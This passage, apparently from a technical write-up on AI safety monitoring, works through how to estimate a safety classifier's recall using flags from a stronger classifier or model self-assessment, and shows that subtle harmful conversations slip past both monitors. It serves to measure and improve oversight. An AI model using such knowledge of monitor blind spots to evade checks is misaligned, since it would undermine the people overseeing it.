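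The stronger classifier's flags would make poor labels. Even if it caught every harmful conversation, only 44% of the conversations it flagged would be harmful at 1% prevalence, and 3% at 0.04%. But people could check the flagged conversations and measure what share of the confirmed harmful ones the safety classifier also caught. That share estimates the safety classifier's recall if the two systems miss conversations independently. At 1% prevalence, finding 246 harmful conversations this way would take about 560 human labels, compared with 24,600 under random sampling.

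The classifier and self-assessment probably aren't independent, because subtle harm is hard for both. Suppose three quarters of harmful conversations are obvious and the rest are subtle. The classifier catches 95% of the obvious ones and 35% of the subtle ones, for a recall of 80%. Self-assessment catches 92% and 36%, for a recall of 78%. The classifier catches 88% of the harmful conversations that self-assessment finds, so using them to estimate its recall gives a figure 8 points too high. Both systems miss about 11% of the harmful conversations. At 1% prevalence, these make up roughly one in 900 of the conversations that neither system flags, and people would have to label a random sample of the unflagged conversations to find them.
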